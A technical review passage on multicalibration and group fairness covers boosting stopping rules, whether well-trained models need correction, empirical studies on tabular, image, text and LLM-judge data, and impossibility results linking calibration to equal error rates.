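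Treating the original model $h$ as one more group adds the missing guarantee. This is possible because the online algorithms accept groups with fractional weights between 0 and 1, as *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* notes. If the whole population is also a group, the bound from the section on multiaccuracy limits the rise in squared error to $4\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is 0.04, and the method still needs about a million cases. Limiting the rise to 0.002 this way would take about eight billion. A wrapper that starts from $h$ and patches only real biases doesn't allow for this rise in error. It may need much more data to guarantee the same group error, but it puts less of the original model's accuracy at risk.

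Boosting methods lie between these two approaches. They start from an existing model, and Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that errors measured on the sample carry over to new cases if the sample size is of order $D/\varepsilon^2$, where $D$ measures how complex the final predictor can become. Rounding only once requires more flexible trees, which increase $D$ and therefore the amount of data needed. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon do not claim a better rate than the roughly $\varepsilon^{-4}$ they give for standard boosting.

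### Where boosting ends up

*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, May 2026) examines how long to run boosting when data is limited. In each round, its general algorithm fits corrections on a calibration set, selects the one that correlates most with the errors on a validation set, and takes a step in that direction.

With exact averages, the predictions converge to a projection. Let $F$ contain every sum of corrections that the auditor could return, and the limits of such sums. For squared loss, the final predictor is the closest to $p^*$ among all predictors formed by adding a member of $F$ to the original model. Its average error against every member of $F$ is zero, and $F$ can be far larger than the auditor's own collection. If the auditor returns only trees with one split, $F$ contains every sum of functions of single features, including smooth curves. If the auditor can only shift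 a fixed list of groups, the limit is the projection from the section on multiaccuracy.

If in every round the auditor finds a correction whose correlation with the errors is at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the best in $F$, then for squared loss the removable error shrinks by at least a fraction $\kappa^2/4$ per round. With $\kappa=0.5$, removing 99% of it takes at most 72 rounds. Nobody can verify $\kappa$ directly, and a poor auditor can stall early.

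The algorithm stops when the average product of the selected correction and the errors, divided by the correction's root-mean-square size, falls below a threshold $\alpha$. The square of this ratio is the drop in squared error on the validation data from the best step in that direction. With $\alpha=0.01$, the algorithm therefore stops when the selected correction would reduce that error by less than 0.0001.

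Ye and Li prove that, with this stopping rule, the average product of any function in $F$ with the errors is at most $2\alpha/\kappa$ times the function's root-mean-square size. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\kappa=0.5$, a group in $F$ that makes up 10% of the population can still have an average error of about 0.13, and a group that makes up 1% can have an error of 0.4. The limit is looser for small groups because the rule depends on total squared error, which hardly changes when a small group is corrected.

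Their sample size is of order $(V+\log(B/\delta))/\alpha^2$, where $V$ is the VC dimension of the auditor's class, $B$ is the number of rounds and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. For $V=20$, $B=72$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.01$, this is about 270,000 cases, ignoring constant factors. Drawing a new validation set in every round would take about 17 million.

The smaller figure needs some caution. Ye and Li suggest using the same data for fitting and validation when data are scarce, but their proof bounds the sampling error as if each round's predictor did not depend on the data. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of rounds accounts for asking many questions, but not for choosing later questions based on earlier answers, which is what went wrong in the coin-flip example.

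### When to stop

Ye and Li tested the method on simulated data whose numerical outcome depends on five continuous features and two yes-or-no features that stand for gender and ethnicity. Compared with white women, the average outcome is 0.7 lower for white men, 0.8 higher for Black women and 0.5 higher for Black men. The noise also varies between groups. They started from a linear model or a random forest and corrected it with constant shifts, linear functions or decision trees. They also varied whether the wrapper split the data into the four demographic groups and how many prediction intervals it used (one, two or four).

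The random forest often had lower squared error than the linear model but larger group errors. The linear model's errors average zero over any feature included in its fit, but the forest's errors need not.

Squared error on new data first fell and then rose as the number of rounds increased. The best stopping point depended on the total size of the steps, so many small steps and a few large ones reached their lowest error at nearly the same total. With more calibration data, the best stopping point came later and the range of acceptable stopping points widened.

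Of several ways to choose when to stop, three-fold cross-validation, which holds out each third of the data in turn to measure the error, performed well in all settings. Stopping after a run of rounds without improvement did slightly worse, because it sets aside extra data for monitoring. The comparison also included fixed totals that grow with the fourth or sixth root of the sample size $N$. For 10,000 cases, these roots are 10 and 4.6, and sixteen times as much data would only double the first total.

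Ye and Li report that using more groups and intervals improved calibration but could slightly raise squared error, especially when the cells were small. At the best stopping point, the corrected model had lower squared error than the original, but ordinary boosting without the calibration requirement had lower error than both. They attribute the difference between boosting and the corrected model to the extra constraints of multicalibration.

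Sampling noise may explain much of the trade-off. The paper proves that, with exact averages, boosting reaches the lowest squared error in its span, and splitting by group and interval only adds corrections to choose from. But with four groups and four intervals, the wrapper has to estimate a separate correction in each of 16 cells, using only a fraction of a limited dataset for each. The trade-off should therefore shrink as the calibration set grows.

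The choice of auditor mattered more than the number of intervals. Constant shifts without a split by group often raised the overall error after a few rounds, while trees usually lowered it or kept it stable. When split by group, constant shifts reduced group errors noticeably but barely changed squared error when the linear model already included gender and ethnicity.

The simulation's design explains the last result. If the four groups are equally common, a linear model that includes gender and ethnicity is off by 0.1 on average in each group. Correcting this with one constant shift per group lowers squared error by 0.01, while the noise that no model can remove averages about 0.43. If the model leaves out gender and ethnicity, the same kind of correction lowers squared error by about 0.32. Constant shifts did become effective in the simulations once the linear model lacked these features.

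When neither the split nor the auditor's features revealed gender or ethnicity, every auditor, including trees, left the group errors almost unchanged. When the relevant groups were complicated combinations of the continuous features, such as the 15% of cases that scored highest on a measure of difficulty, trees reduced both group error and squared error much more than constant or linear corrections did. Ye and Li recommend building known groups into the auditor, and using trees when little is known in advance about where the model fails.

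## Is the wrapper needed when the original model was trained well?

Training the original model also lowers a loss, usually squared error or log loss, and any group error that a wrapper can correct is part of the squared error that remains after training. A good enough model has very little of it. For any group, or any group within a prediction interval, the average error is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/s}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the model's mean squared error against $p^*$ and $s$ is the share of the population in that group or in that part of it. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0004, the average error inside a group with 5% of the population is at most 0.09.

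Few models come this close to $p^*$, and nobody can check whether a particular model does. Błasiok and colleagues therefore asked whether training also removes group errors from models that stay far from $p^*$.

### What minimising the loss achieves

Their answer concerns neural networks. The group class contains every function, with values between −1 and 1, that a network with $k$ nodes can compute from a case's record and its prediction. This covers any group that a small network can recognise, and any such group within a range of predictions. Take a larger network $p$ with $n$ nodes whose squared error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any $n$-node network can reach. The theorem states that

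$$\big|\,E[\,c(x,p(x))\,(y-p(x))\,]\,\big|\le\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}\quad\text{for every } c \text{ in the class},$$

except at no more than $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$.

To prove this, suppose some $c$ violates the inequality. Then adding a suitable multiple of $c$ to $p$ and clipping the result lowers squared error by more than $\alpha+\varepsilon$, by the same calculation as for a patch. A single network with $n+k+2$ nodes can compute the result. It contains $p$, feeds the prediction into $c$, and uses two more nodes for the clipping. The best network of that size therefore has squared error more than $\alpha+\varepsilon$ below that of $p$. If the extra $k+2$ nodes can lower the best possible squared error by at most $\alpha$, then $p$ is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best network of its own size, which contradicts the assumption about $p$.

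The argument fails only at sizes where $k+2$ extra nodes lower the best possible error by more than $\alpha$. There are at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ such sizes, because squared error starts at 1 or less and never falls below 0. If the size increases in steps of $k+2$, a drop that large can happen at most $1/\alpha$ times, and there are $k+2$ such sequences of sizes.

With $k=10$ and a guarantee of 0.1, split equally between $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, there are at most 2,400 unlucky sizes, so a size picked at random below a million has at most a 0.24% chance of being one of them. With a guarantee of 0.01, the limit rises to 240,000 sizes, and training must come within 0.00005 of the lowest possible squared error. Even then, predictions for a group with 10% of the population can be off by 0.1 on average, because the guarantee weights errors by population share.

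Penalising network size removes the unlucky cases. Suppose the trainer minimises squared error plus $1/N$ for every node. If the network had a violation larger than $\sqrt\alpha$, adding $k+2$ nodes could lower the squared error by more than $\alpha$ while raising the penalty by $(k+2)/N$. So once $N$ is at least $(k+2)/\alpha$, the network that minimises the penalised error has no such violation. For $k=10$ and violations of at most 0.1, $N=1{,}200$ is enough.

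Błasiok and colleagues showed that the number of unlucky sizes is the smallest possible, up to a constant, for models that depend on a limited number of yes-or-no features, but they could not show this for neural networks. For the models with limited features, some populations have on the order of $k/\alpha$ sizes at which the most accurate model is not even multiaccurate.

The theorem assumes exact population averages and training that finds a nearly optimal network of a given size. Real training uses a finite sample and stochastic gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find the minimum. Błasiok and colleagues warn that their result does not mean optimising a neural network automatically makes it fair. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon add that the result does not identify which groups a given network covers.

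The theorem also requires a family of models in which a slightly larger model can include the correction. Logistic regression is not such a family, and its most accurate model may be miscalibrated even on the population as a whole. A wrapper is therefore likely to correct little in a flexible model trained on plenty of data, and more in a simple one.

### Nine datasets with and without a correction

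Hansen and colleagues tested this on five datasets of tables, two of images and two of text.

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Cases | Examples of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Californian earns over $50,000 | 195,665 | Black women, seniors |
| Mortgages | Texan application accepted | 114,185 | Applicants by race, sex and ethnicity |
| Bank marketing | Client opens a term deposit | 45,211 | Retired people, under-30s |
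| Credit default | Cardholder defaults | 30,000 | Married people over 60 |
| Medical visits | Household makes ten or more visits | 11,079 | Age bands, regions |
| CelebA photographs | Hair colour | 202,599 | People wearing hats |
| Camelyon17 slides | Tissue contains a tumour | 455,954 | Each hospital |
| Civil Comments | Comment is toxic | 447,998 | Comments that mention Muslims |
| Amazon reviews | Review is positive | 399,980 | Reviews containing "book" |

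Each dataset had roughly 10 to 20 overlapping groups, each with at least 0.5% of the cases. The base models for tabular data were small neural networks, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression, naive Bayes and support vector machines. Those for images and text were much larger neural networks, some with about 85 million weights.

The researchers kept 20% of each dataset for testing and 20% for choosing settings. They either trained on all of the remaining 60% or withheld a share of it for the correction, which ranged from a few percent to all of it for tables and was 20% or 40% for images and text. They compared two kinds of group correction, the 2017 algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a 2023 family of methods by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao that treats correction as a game between two learning algorithms. They also tried three methods that ignore groups: isotonic regression,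 Platt scaling, and temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by one number.

The table shows the worst group's calibration error, averaged over nearby predictions, with the percentage of correct yes-or-no decisions in brackets. For each method, Hansen and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest worst-group error on the validation data.

| Model and data | No correction | 2017 algorithm | Game-based | Isotonic |
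|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, income | 0.058 (81.2) | 0.063 (61.5) | 0.055 (81.0) | 0.057 (81.1) |
| Neural network, mortgages | 0.092 (82.4) | 0.076 (75.4) | 0.065 (82.9) | 0.071 (83.1) |
| Neural network, bank marketing | 0.046 (90.1) | 0.039 (87.9) | 0.039 (90.0) | 0.040 (90.0) |
| Neural network, credit default | 0.061 (81.9) | 0.049 (78.1) | 0.073 (78.1) | 0.059 (78.1) |
| Neural network, medical visits | 0.086 (86.4) | 0.104 (83.5) | 0.076 (86.4) | 0.089 (86.4) |
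| Logistic regression, mortgages | 0.101 (82.7) | 0.040 (83.0) | 0.076 (83.3) | 0.087 (83.2) |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 0.287 (71.4) | 0.104 (83.5) | 0.155 (82.8) | 0.122 (83.1) |

Hansen and colleagues conclude that group corrections do not improve on ordinary training for neural networks on tabular data. Random forests and logistic regression also usually had little left to correct, with mortgages as the main exception. Support vector machines, decision trees and naive Bayes almost always gained 0.05 or more, because their raw scores are poor probabilities. The researchers treated the support vector machine's yes-or-no answers as predictions of 1 and 0, so almost any recalibration would have helped.

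### A correction that threw the model away

The drop in accuracy from 81.2% to 61.5% on the income data probably comes from starting without a trained model, not from correcting one for group calibration. When Hansen and colleagues withheld all the training data, none remained to train a base model, so the correction started from a prediction of 1/2 for everyone. In 24 of the 30 combinations of model and table, the 2017 algorithm has exactly the same results as it does for at least one other kind of model on the same data. The likeliest explanation is that the selection rule picked the setting that withholds all the training data. The rule used only the worst group's calibration error, which can be low even for a predictor based only on group membership. On the credit data, such a predictor was right 78.1% of the time, about the same as predicting that nobody defaults.

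The study did not measure squared error, but accuracy gives limits on it. If a calibrated predictor makes the wrong yes-or-no decision in a fraction $e$ of cases, its squared error lies between $e/2$ and $e(1-e)$. For the income data, the original network's squared error would be at most 0.153 and the group-only predictor's at least 0.19. These limits are approximate because both predictors were slightly miscalibrated. This is the careless run described in the section on squared error. Someone tuning a wrapper should choose its settings by squared error as well as group error.

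### When isotonic regression is enough

Isotonic regression did nearly as well as the group methods in many of these comparisons. It has no settings to tune, while a full search over the settings of the group methods took one to two hours on 100,000 cases. It also can't raise squared error on the data used to fit it, because one of the rising curves it can choose leaves every prediction unchanged.

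A single curve can correct predictions for many groups at once if their errors have a common cause. Naive Bayes, for example, tends to be overconfident about everyone, so moving all its extreme predictions towards the middle helps every group. But if two groups get the same prediction and it is too high for one and too low for the other, as with groups A and B in the first section, no curve can correct both.

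Logistic regression on the mortgage data is closer to the second situation. The 2017 algorithm cut its worst-group error from 0.101 to 0.040, while isotonic regression reached only 0.087. The gap widened when Hansen and colleagues repeated the experiment with other groups, including loan types and the federal agency that supervised the lender. The worst-group error fell from 0.168 to 0.026, and accuracy rose from 82.7% to 86.2%. By the limits above, the new accuracy implies a squared error of at most about 0.119. The worst-group error of a random forest, which can combine such features by itself, fell from 0.053 to 0.027, and its accuracy barely changed. This fits the theory, since logistic regression had more left to correct.

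*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) also found isotonic regression a strong competitor. In one comparison of five recalibration methods, only isotonic regression lowered the overall error, from 0.079 to 0.073, and it had the lowest multicalibration error, 0.032, down from 0.047. But a method that ignores groups can also increase the multicalibration error, as Platt scaling did by raising it to 0.406.

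Some of the apparent failures on small tables are probably due to noise in the test. The medical-visits test set has about 2,200 households, and its smallest group has about 140. Even a predictor equal to $p^*$ would show an error of roughly 0.02 to 0.07 on so few cases, depending on how its predictions are spread. The original error for the worst of the 14 groups was 0.086, which leaves little room for a measurable improvement.

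### Images and text

On images and text, the 2017 algorithm improved the worst group's calibration error in five of six cases, sometimes by more than half.

| Model and data | No correction | 2017 algorithm | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, tumour tissue | 0.076 (96.5) | 0.018 (97.8) | 0.031 (97.7) |
| DenseNet, tumour tissue | 0.047 (97.4) | 0.018 (97.0) | 0.047 (97.2) |
| Vision transformer, hair colour | 0.068 (92.0) | 0.031 (92.6) | 0.057 (92.2) |
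| ResNet, hair colour | 0.028 (94.5) | 0.024 (93.4) | 0.051 (93.3) |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 (91.5) | 0.043 (91.5) | 0.032 (91.6) |
| ResNet, product reviews | 0.094 (86.7) | 0.047 (84.8) | 0.078 (86.3) |

Hansen and colleagues suggest that the large networks had not learned the features that define the groups. These datasets are also larger than most of the tabular ones, so the correction has more cases in each cell. Meta used MCGrad on production models that often already predicted well, and its experience also suggests that useful corrections remain when there is a lot of data.

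The transformers lost no accuracy, but the two ResNets lost 1.1 and 1.9 percentage points. One likely reason is that the transformers had already learned from other data and needed only fine-tuning, while the ResNets and the DenseNet started from scratch. Withholding 20% or 40% of the training cases lowers accuracy more when a model has no other data to learn from. The researchers also used the same training settings however much data they withheld, which may have hurt the models trained on less data.

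### Train on everything, or train on part and correct?

An owner with a fixed number of labelled cases can train on all of them, or train on some and use the rest for a correction. In slides for their paper, Hansen, Devic and colleagues call comparing these two options the "fair" comparison, and the uncorrected models in the tables above were trained on all the training data. Many other tests of post-processing start from a finished model and use extra holdout data for the correction. That suits a client who bought the model, but an owner could have trained on those cases.

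For the neural network on the mortgage data, worst-group error was lowest with 40% of the training data withheld, but accuracy was highest with 10% withheld. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower at 40% than at 10%. Across the tables, the trade-off was clearest when 40–80% of the data was used for the correction, which is more than most model owners would set aside.

The tradeoff depends on the amount of data. Suppose a model has 200 adjustable numbers and the outcome has a chance variance of 0.2, the average of $p^*(1-p^*)$. Each number fitted to $N$ cases adds about $0.2/N$ to the squared error, as does a patch fitted to noise. Suppose also that the correction fits one shift in each of 40 separate cells. The table gives the added squared error compared with a model trained on all 10,000 cases and left uncorrected.

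| Share withheld | Cost of training on less | Noise in the 40 shifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0004 | 0.0080 | 0.0084 |
| 25% | 0.0013 | 0.0032 | 0.0045 |
| 50% | 0.0040 | 0.0016 | 0.0056 |

Now suppose the model's predictions are 0.15 too low for a fifth of the population, no matter how much data it is trained on. Removing this bias lowers squared error by $0.2\times0.15^2=0.0045$, but withholding a quarter of the data from training raises it by about the same amount. With 100,000 cases, withholding data raises squared error by a tenth as much, so the correction keeps 90% of its benefit. With 2,000 cases, the increase would be about 0.023, five times the benefit.

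A correction that only breaks even on squared error can still be worthwhile. Each of the 40 cells has about 62 withheld cases, so its typical error after the correction is about 0.06, compared with an initial error of 0.15 for the affected fifth of the population. The owner could also reduce the added squared error by patching only the cells that are clearly off. Once the owner knows which groups are affected, adding them to the model as features and retraining on all 10,000 cases may add less still, since fitting forty extra numbers would increase squared error by only 0.0008. A client who can't retrain the model doesn't have this option.

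In the study by Hansen and colleagues, the evidence that splitting the data is unnecessary comes from the uncorrected models, and it is strongest for neural networks on tabular data. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon instead base their case against splitting on the study's finding that isotonic regression sometimes gave better multicalibration than an explicit group correction, but isotonic regression also used withheld cases.

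### Using the training data twice

Withholding data would be unnecessary if the correction could reuse the training cases. Hansen and colleagues trained every model on all the training data and corrected it on the same cases. This worked for simple models with a lot of data. For logistic regression, the worst-group error fell from 0.101 to 0.035 on the mortgage data and from 0.063 to 0.038 on the income data, and accuracy rose slightly on both. For the neural network on the income data, the worst-group error fell from 0.058 to 0.040 with no loss of accuracy.

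The correction failed badly for random forests, raising the worst group's error from 0.050 to 0.120 on income and from 0.082 to 0.221 on medical visits. A forest's predictions for its training cases lie close to the actual outcomes. The event may have happened in almost every training case predicted at 0.8, so the correction raises those predictions towards 1, even though 0.8 may have been about right for new cases.

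Table size mattered too. On the two smallest tables, credit default and medical visits, reusing the training data also raised the calibration error of logistic regression's worst group, from 0.056 to 0.073 and from 0.083 to 0.105. Logistic regression has too few parameters to memorise thousands of cases, so the increase probably comes from the correction fitting noise in small cells.

### Changing the training instead

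Withholding data may hurt small groups most, because they have few training cases to spare. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*, Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2024) tested whether data augmentation, which creates artificial training cases, could avoid this harm. They predicted income or employment from census records for the ten most populous US states in four years, which gives 80 tasks. They tracked up to 81 groups at a time, up to 55 of which each made up less than 0.25% of the population.

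Their main method was Mixup, which trains on blends of two cases. For example, blending 70% of a person who earned over $50,000 with 30% of one who did not mixes their features in those proportions and gives a target of 0.7. The model then learns from intermediate targets as well as zeros and ones. Fair Mixup, a variant from earlier work, pairs members of a minority group with non-members and adds a penalty for unfairness between them.

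Halevy and colleagues compared 13 training procedures, including some that held out 25% of the training data for a multiaccuracy or multicalibration correction. Fair Mixup worsened both balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and negative cases) and group calibration in nearly every experiment. It beat post-processing only when protecting a single group, the task it was designed for. Plain Mixup did better than ordinary training, especially for small groups. Mixup followed by a multicalibration correction did better still, improving balanced accuracy and multicalibration violation, taken together, by up to 14.22% on average.

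The gain from the combination suggests that a correction can be worth the data it uses even when training has improved. But balanced accuracy weights rare and common outcomes equally, so improving it doesn't imply lower squared error. Mixup also requires access to training, which a client who can only query the model lacks.

### Corrections without clean labels

Another way to reduce this drawback is to use data that the model's training could not easily have used. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, Futami and Ishida correct a model using weak labels, which give some information about the outcomes but not a correct label for each case. One common form combines known positive cases with cases whose outcomes are unknown. For example, a hospital might have a registry of patients with a confirmed disease and a large archive of people who were never tested for it.

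Let $\pi$ be the share of positive cases in the population, and let $c$ be 1 for the members of a cell and 0 for everyone else. The error that the wrapper needs to estimate can be written as

$$E[\,c\,(y-p)\,]=\pi\,E[\,c\mid y=1\,]-E[\,c\,p\,].$$

We can estimate the first term on the right from the positive sample alone, and the second from the unlabelled sample alone. Suppose 10% of the population has the disease, 30% of the confirmed patients fall in the cell, and the cell holds 5% of the unlabelled people, where the average prediction is 0.4. The weighted error is $0.1\times0.3-0.05\times0.4=0.01$. Dividing by the cell's share gives a bias of 0.2, so the true rate in the cell is 0.6. With 1,000 confirmed patients, the positive sample contributes a standard error of about 0.03 to this rate.

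The method assumes that $\pi$ is known. If the hospital used 8% when the true share is 10%, it would calculate a rate of 0.48 for the cell. The same mistake would lower the estimated rate in every cell by a fifth, and a wrapper that used these estimates would make the predictions too low for everyone. The confirmed patients must also be typical of all positive cases. A registry that contains mostly severe cases would bias the correction towards the groups where severe cases are common.

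Two unlabelled samples can be enough if they contain known and different shares of positives. Suppose 30% of people in one region have the disease and 10% in another, and that patients have the same mix of characteristics in both regions, as do healthy people. If a cell holds 8% of the first region and 4% of the second, then it must hold 22% of all patients and 2% of all healthy people. The disease rate among the cell's members in the first region is therefore 82.5%. The calculation divides by the difference between the two shares, 0.2 here, which makes sampling noise about five times as large, so two regions with nearly equal rates would be useless.

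Futami and Ishida prove that with positive and unlabelled samples, the estimation error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups and intervals, as it does with clean labels. Their wrapper uses these estimates to patch the model. In their experiments, estimates from weak labels could track those from clean labels, and models trained on weak labels were often less well calibrated. Weak labels could also improve the calibration of models trained on clean ones, so an owner could train on every clean label and correct the model with weak labels, which are cheaper to collect. The bound on estimation error assumes that the model was built without the weak samples, so the method still needs a holdout set, but that set doesn't need clean labels.

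### Language models that nobody retrains

The trade-off is different for a large language model, because its users rarely want to retrain it on a few thousand labelled answers, so using those answers for a correction takes no training data away from it. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues compared five post-processing methods for correcting scores that estimate whether a language model's answer is right. They tested the methods on four language models and measured squared error and accuracy. Every method did better than the original scores. A method that fits a line to the scores within groups and intervals had the lowest squared error, and a logistic regression with group terms had the highest accuracy.

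According to Hansen and colleagues, this work stopped a version of the 2017 algorithm as soon as the squared error on held-out cases failed to fall. In their own study, they selected settings by worst-group calibration error, which can favour a predictor that discards the model. The difference in selection rules may partly explain why the two sets of results differ.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers. Such a judge can be biased, for instance towards answers from its own family of models, so the correction works on groups of answers instead of groups of people. Across 14 pairs of a dataset and a type of bias, drawn from five datasets, MCGrad always had a lower group calibration error than both methods that ignore groups. Two simpler group methods sometimes failed to do so, mostly on the two smallest datasets. MCGrad also had the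 lowest log loss and the highest accuracy on all five datasets, though the simpler group methods tied its accuracy on one. Accurate grading and group calibration therefore improved together, although log loss is not squared error.

Two studies covered in earlier sections, by Jin and colleagues and by Fedorova and colleagues, give direct evidence on squared error: group corrections lowered it on new cases. Fedorova and colleagues note that their method, like any batch multicalibration, needs labelled answers to a representative sample of the questions the model will be used on. Collecting these answers can be the main expense, and a correction fitted to one subject may not carry over to another.

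## When do group guarantees and overall accuracy conflict?

The increases in squared error described so far come from rounding, loose tolerances and sampling noise. Sampling noise probably also explains much of the trade-off between calibration and accuracy that Ye and Li found with limited data. More labelled data and finer intervals shrink all of these increases. Some other fairness conditions lower accuracy no matter how much data there is, because the true probabilities $p^*$ do not satisfy them.

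### Conditions that the true probabilities meet or violate

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration compare predictions with $p^*$, so $p^*$ satisfies both exactly for every group. It also has the lowest squared error of any predictor. Moving towards $p^*$ therefore reduces both squared error and group errors, which is why a wrapper can guarantee a squared error within $6\alpha$ of the best available model's.

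Equal selection rates and equal error rates compare groups with each other, and $p^*$ usually violates these conditions. A yes-or-no classifier has equal selection rates if it assigns yes to the same share of every group. It has equal false positive rates if, among people whose outcome is 0, it assigns yes to the same share of every group.

A predictor's squared error exceeds that of $p^*$ by its average squared distance from $p^*$. So if every predictor that satisfies a condition is at least a root-mean-square distance $d$ from $p^*$, meeting that condition raises squared error by at least $d^2$ over that of $p^*$. More data can help a model approach $p^*$, but it cannot reduce $d$.

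The rain example from the first section shows how sharply group guarantees and overall accuracy can conflict. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave city A an 80% chance of rain every day and city B a 20% chance. The most accurate yes-or-no rule predicts rain every day in A and never in B, and it is wrong on 20% of days. But on dry days, it predicts rain 100% of the time in A and 0% of the time in B.

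Nothing in the records separates a city's wet days from its dry ones, so a rule that predicts rain on a randomly chosen share $q$ of a city's days has a false positive rate of $q$ there. Equal false positive rates therefore require the same $q$ in both cities. The rule is then wrong on $0.2q+0.8(1-q)$ of the days in A and on $0.8q+0.2(1-q)$ of the days in B, which averages to 50% for any $q$. Requiring equal selection rates has the same effect. Giving both cities the same probability forecast raises the squared error against $p^*$ from 0 to at least 0.09.

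Only a new kind of measurement that distinguished wet days from dry ones in advance could reduce the error, by changing $p^*$. A longer weather record would not help. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine the mayor of city A complaining that her dry days were just as dry as those in B, so the forecaster should not have been more pessimistic about them. They answer that nobody could have identified those days beforehand.

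The unavoidable loss of accuracy is relative to the best possible predictor. Correcting a flawed model can narrow a gap in error rates and also make the model more accurate overall, as it did for the face classifier, though the corrected classifier made more mistakes on men.

### The impossibility result

The same conflict arose in a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can rarely satisfy both sides. They considered three conditions:

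- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People whose outcome is 1 have the same average score in both groups.
- People whose outcome is 0 have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the score predicts every outcome perfectly or the two groups have the same outcome rate.

The proof is short. Let $r$ be a group's outcome rate, $a_1$ the average score of its members with outcome 1, and $a_0$ the average score of those with outcome 0. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to $r$, so

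$$r\,a_1+(1-r)\,a_0=r,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a_0=\frac{r}{1-r}\,(1-a_1).$$

If two groups share the same $a_1$ and $a_0$ but have different rates, the equation can hold for both only when $a_1=1$ and $a_0=0$, meaning prediction is perfect. Suppose the rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and people with outcome 1 have an average score of 0.6 in both groups. People with outcome 0 must then average 0.40 in the first group and 0.17 in the second. The proof uses only each group's average score, so multiaccuracy on the two groups is enough to cause the conflict.

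Kleinberg and colleagues show that even if all three conditions hold only approximately, the groups must have nearly equal rates or the predictions must be nearly perfect.

Even when the groups have equal rates, satisfying all three conditions can increase squared error. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each has outcome 1. The records show which half in the first group but give no information in the second. The true probabilities are therefore 0 or 1 in the first group and 1/2 in the second, so the average true probability among people with outcome 1 is 1 in the first group and 1/2 in the second. Predicting 1/2 for everyone satisfies all three conditions, but it ignores the first group's records and raises the squared error against $p^*$ from 0 to 0.125.

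### Equal error rates from a multicalibrated predictor

An organisation may still want equal error rates, or a regulator may require them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggested applying a corrective step to a multicalibrated predictor. In *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) worked out such a method for overlapping groups.

It puts a price $\lambda_g$, which may be negative, on false positives in each group $g$. Let $g(x)$ be 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and let $\beta_g$ be the group's share of all people with outcome 0. A false positive for a person with record $x$ then costs $1+\Lambda(x)$, where $\Lambda(x)=\sum_g\lambda_g\,(g(x)-\beta_g)$, and a false negative costs 1. If the predicted probability is $f(x)$, saying yes has an expected cost of $(1-f)(1+\Lambda)$ and saying no has an expected cost of $f$. As long as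 $2+\Lambda(x)$ is positive, the best rule is to say yes when

$$f(x)>\frac{1+\Lambda(x)}{2+\Lambda(x)}.$$

The threshold is 1/2 with no prices, 2/3 when a person's prices add up to $\Lambda=1$, and 1/3 when they add up to $-0.5$. Twenty overlapping groups can have more than a million intersections, but the method needs only twenty prices, not a threshold for each intersection.

The algorithm finds the prices as follows.

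1. Start with every price at zero.
2. Classify a sample of unlabelled cases with the current thresholds. Estimate each group's false positive rate by treating $1-f(x)$ as the chance that a person's outcome is 0.
3. Raise the price for groups whose rate is too high and lower it for groups whose rate is too low.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. For each new case, pick one of the resulting classifiers at random.

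Step 2 does not use outcomes, but the accuracy of its estimates depends on $f$. If $f$'s predictions are too low for the group members whom the classifier labels positive, the estimated false positive rate will be too high. The method therefore requires $f$ to be multicalibrated for the groups, the classifiers in a comparison class, the intersections of the two, and the threshold rules that the algorithm might use.

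Under those conditions and with a tolerance of $\alpha$, the classifier's error is at most $5\alpha+4\sqrt\alpha$ above that of the best classifier in the comparison class that satisfies the same limit on false positive gaps. This bound is 0.45 at $\alpha=0.01$, which is too large to be useful, and about 0.04 at $\alpha=0.0001$. It doesn't include any accuracy lost by imposing the equal-error condition itself.

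In practice the method did much better than the bound guarantees. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues tested it on Pennsylvania census data, with groups defined by gender and race. They started from ordinary boosted trees with no guarantee of multicalibration. With the limit set at 0.01, the largest gap was 0.0098 and the classifier was wrong in 19.87% of cases. For limits from 0.003 to 0.01, they report large reductions in the gaps with only modest increases in error.

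The limit is weaker for small groups because the method multiplies each group's gap in false positive rate by the share of the population that belongs to the group and has outcome 0. If that share is 2%, a limit of 0.01 allows the group's false positive rate to differ from the overall rate by up to 50 percentage points. The classifier also needs each person's group memberships as input, and using race this way is illegal in US consumer lending, for example.

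The main advantage is that an organisation can train one multicalibrated predictor and later tighten, loosen or drop the equal-error condition without retraining. A classifier trained to equalise errors may have lost the information needed to undo that choice.

### Accuracy at different levels of fairness

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, measured how accuracy changes as such conditions tighten. Their method also adds a term for each group to the loss of a decision, but the classifier is not given the sensitive attribute and has to predict it. They compared the method with two other post-processing methods and two that build fairness into training. The tasks were predicting income from census records (48,842 people in one dataset and about 1.66 million in another), rearrest from 5,278 COMPAS records, and job titles from 393,423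 short biographies. For each method, they tightened the tolerance until fairness stopped improving.

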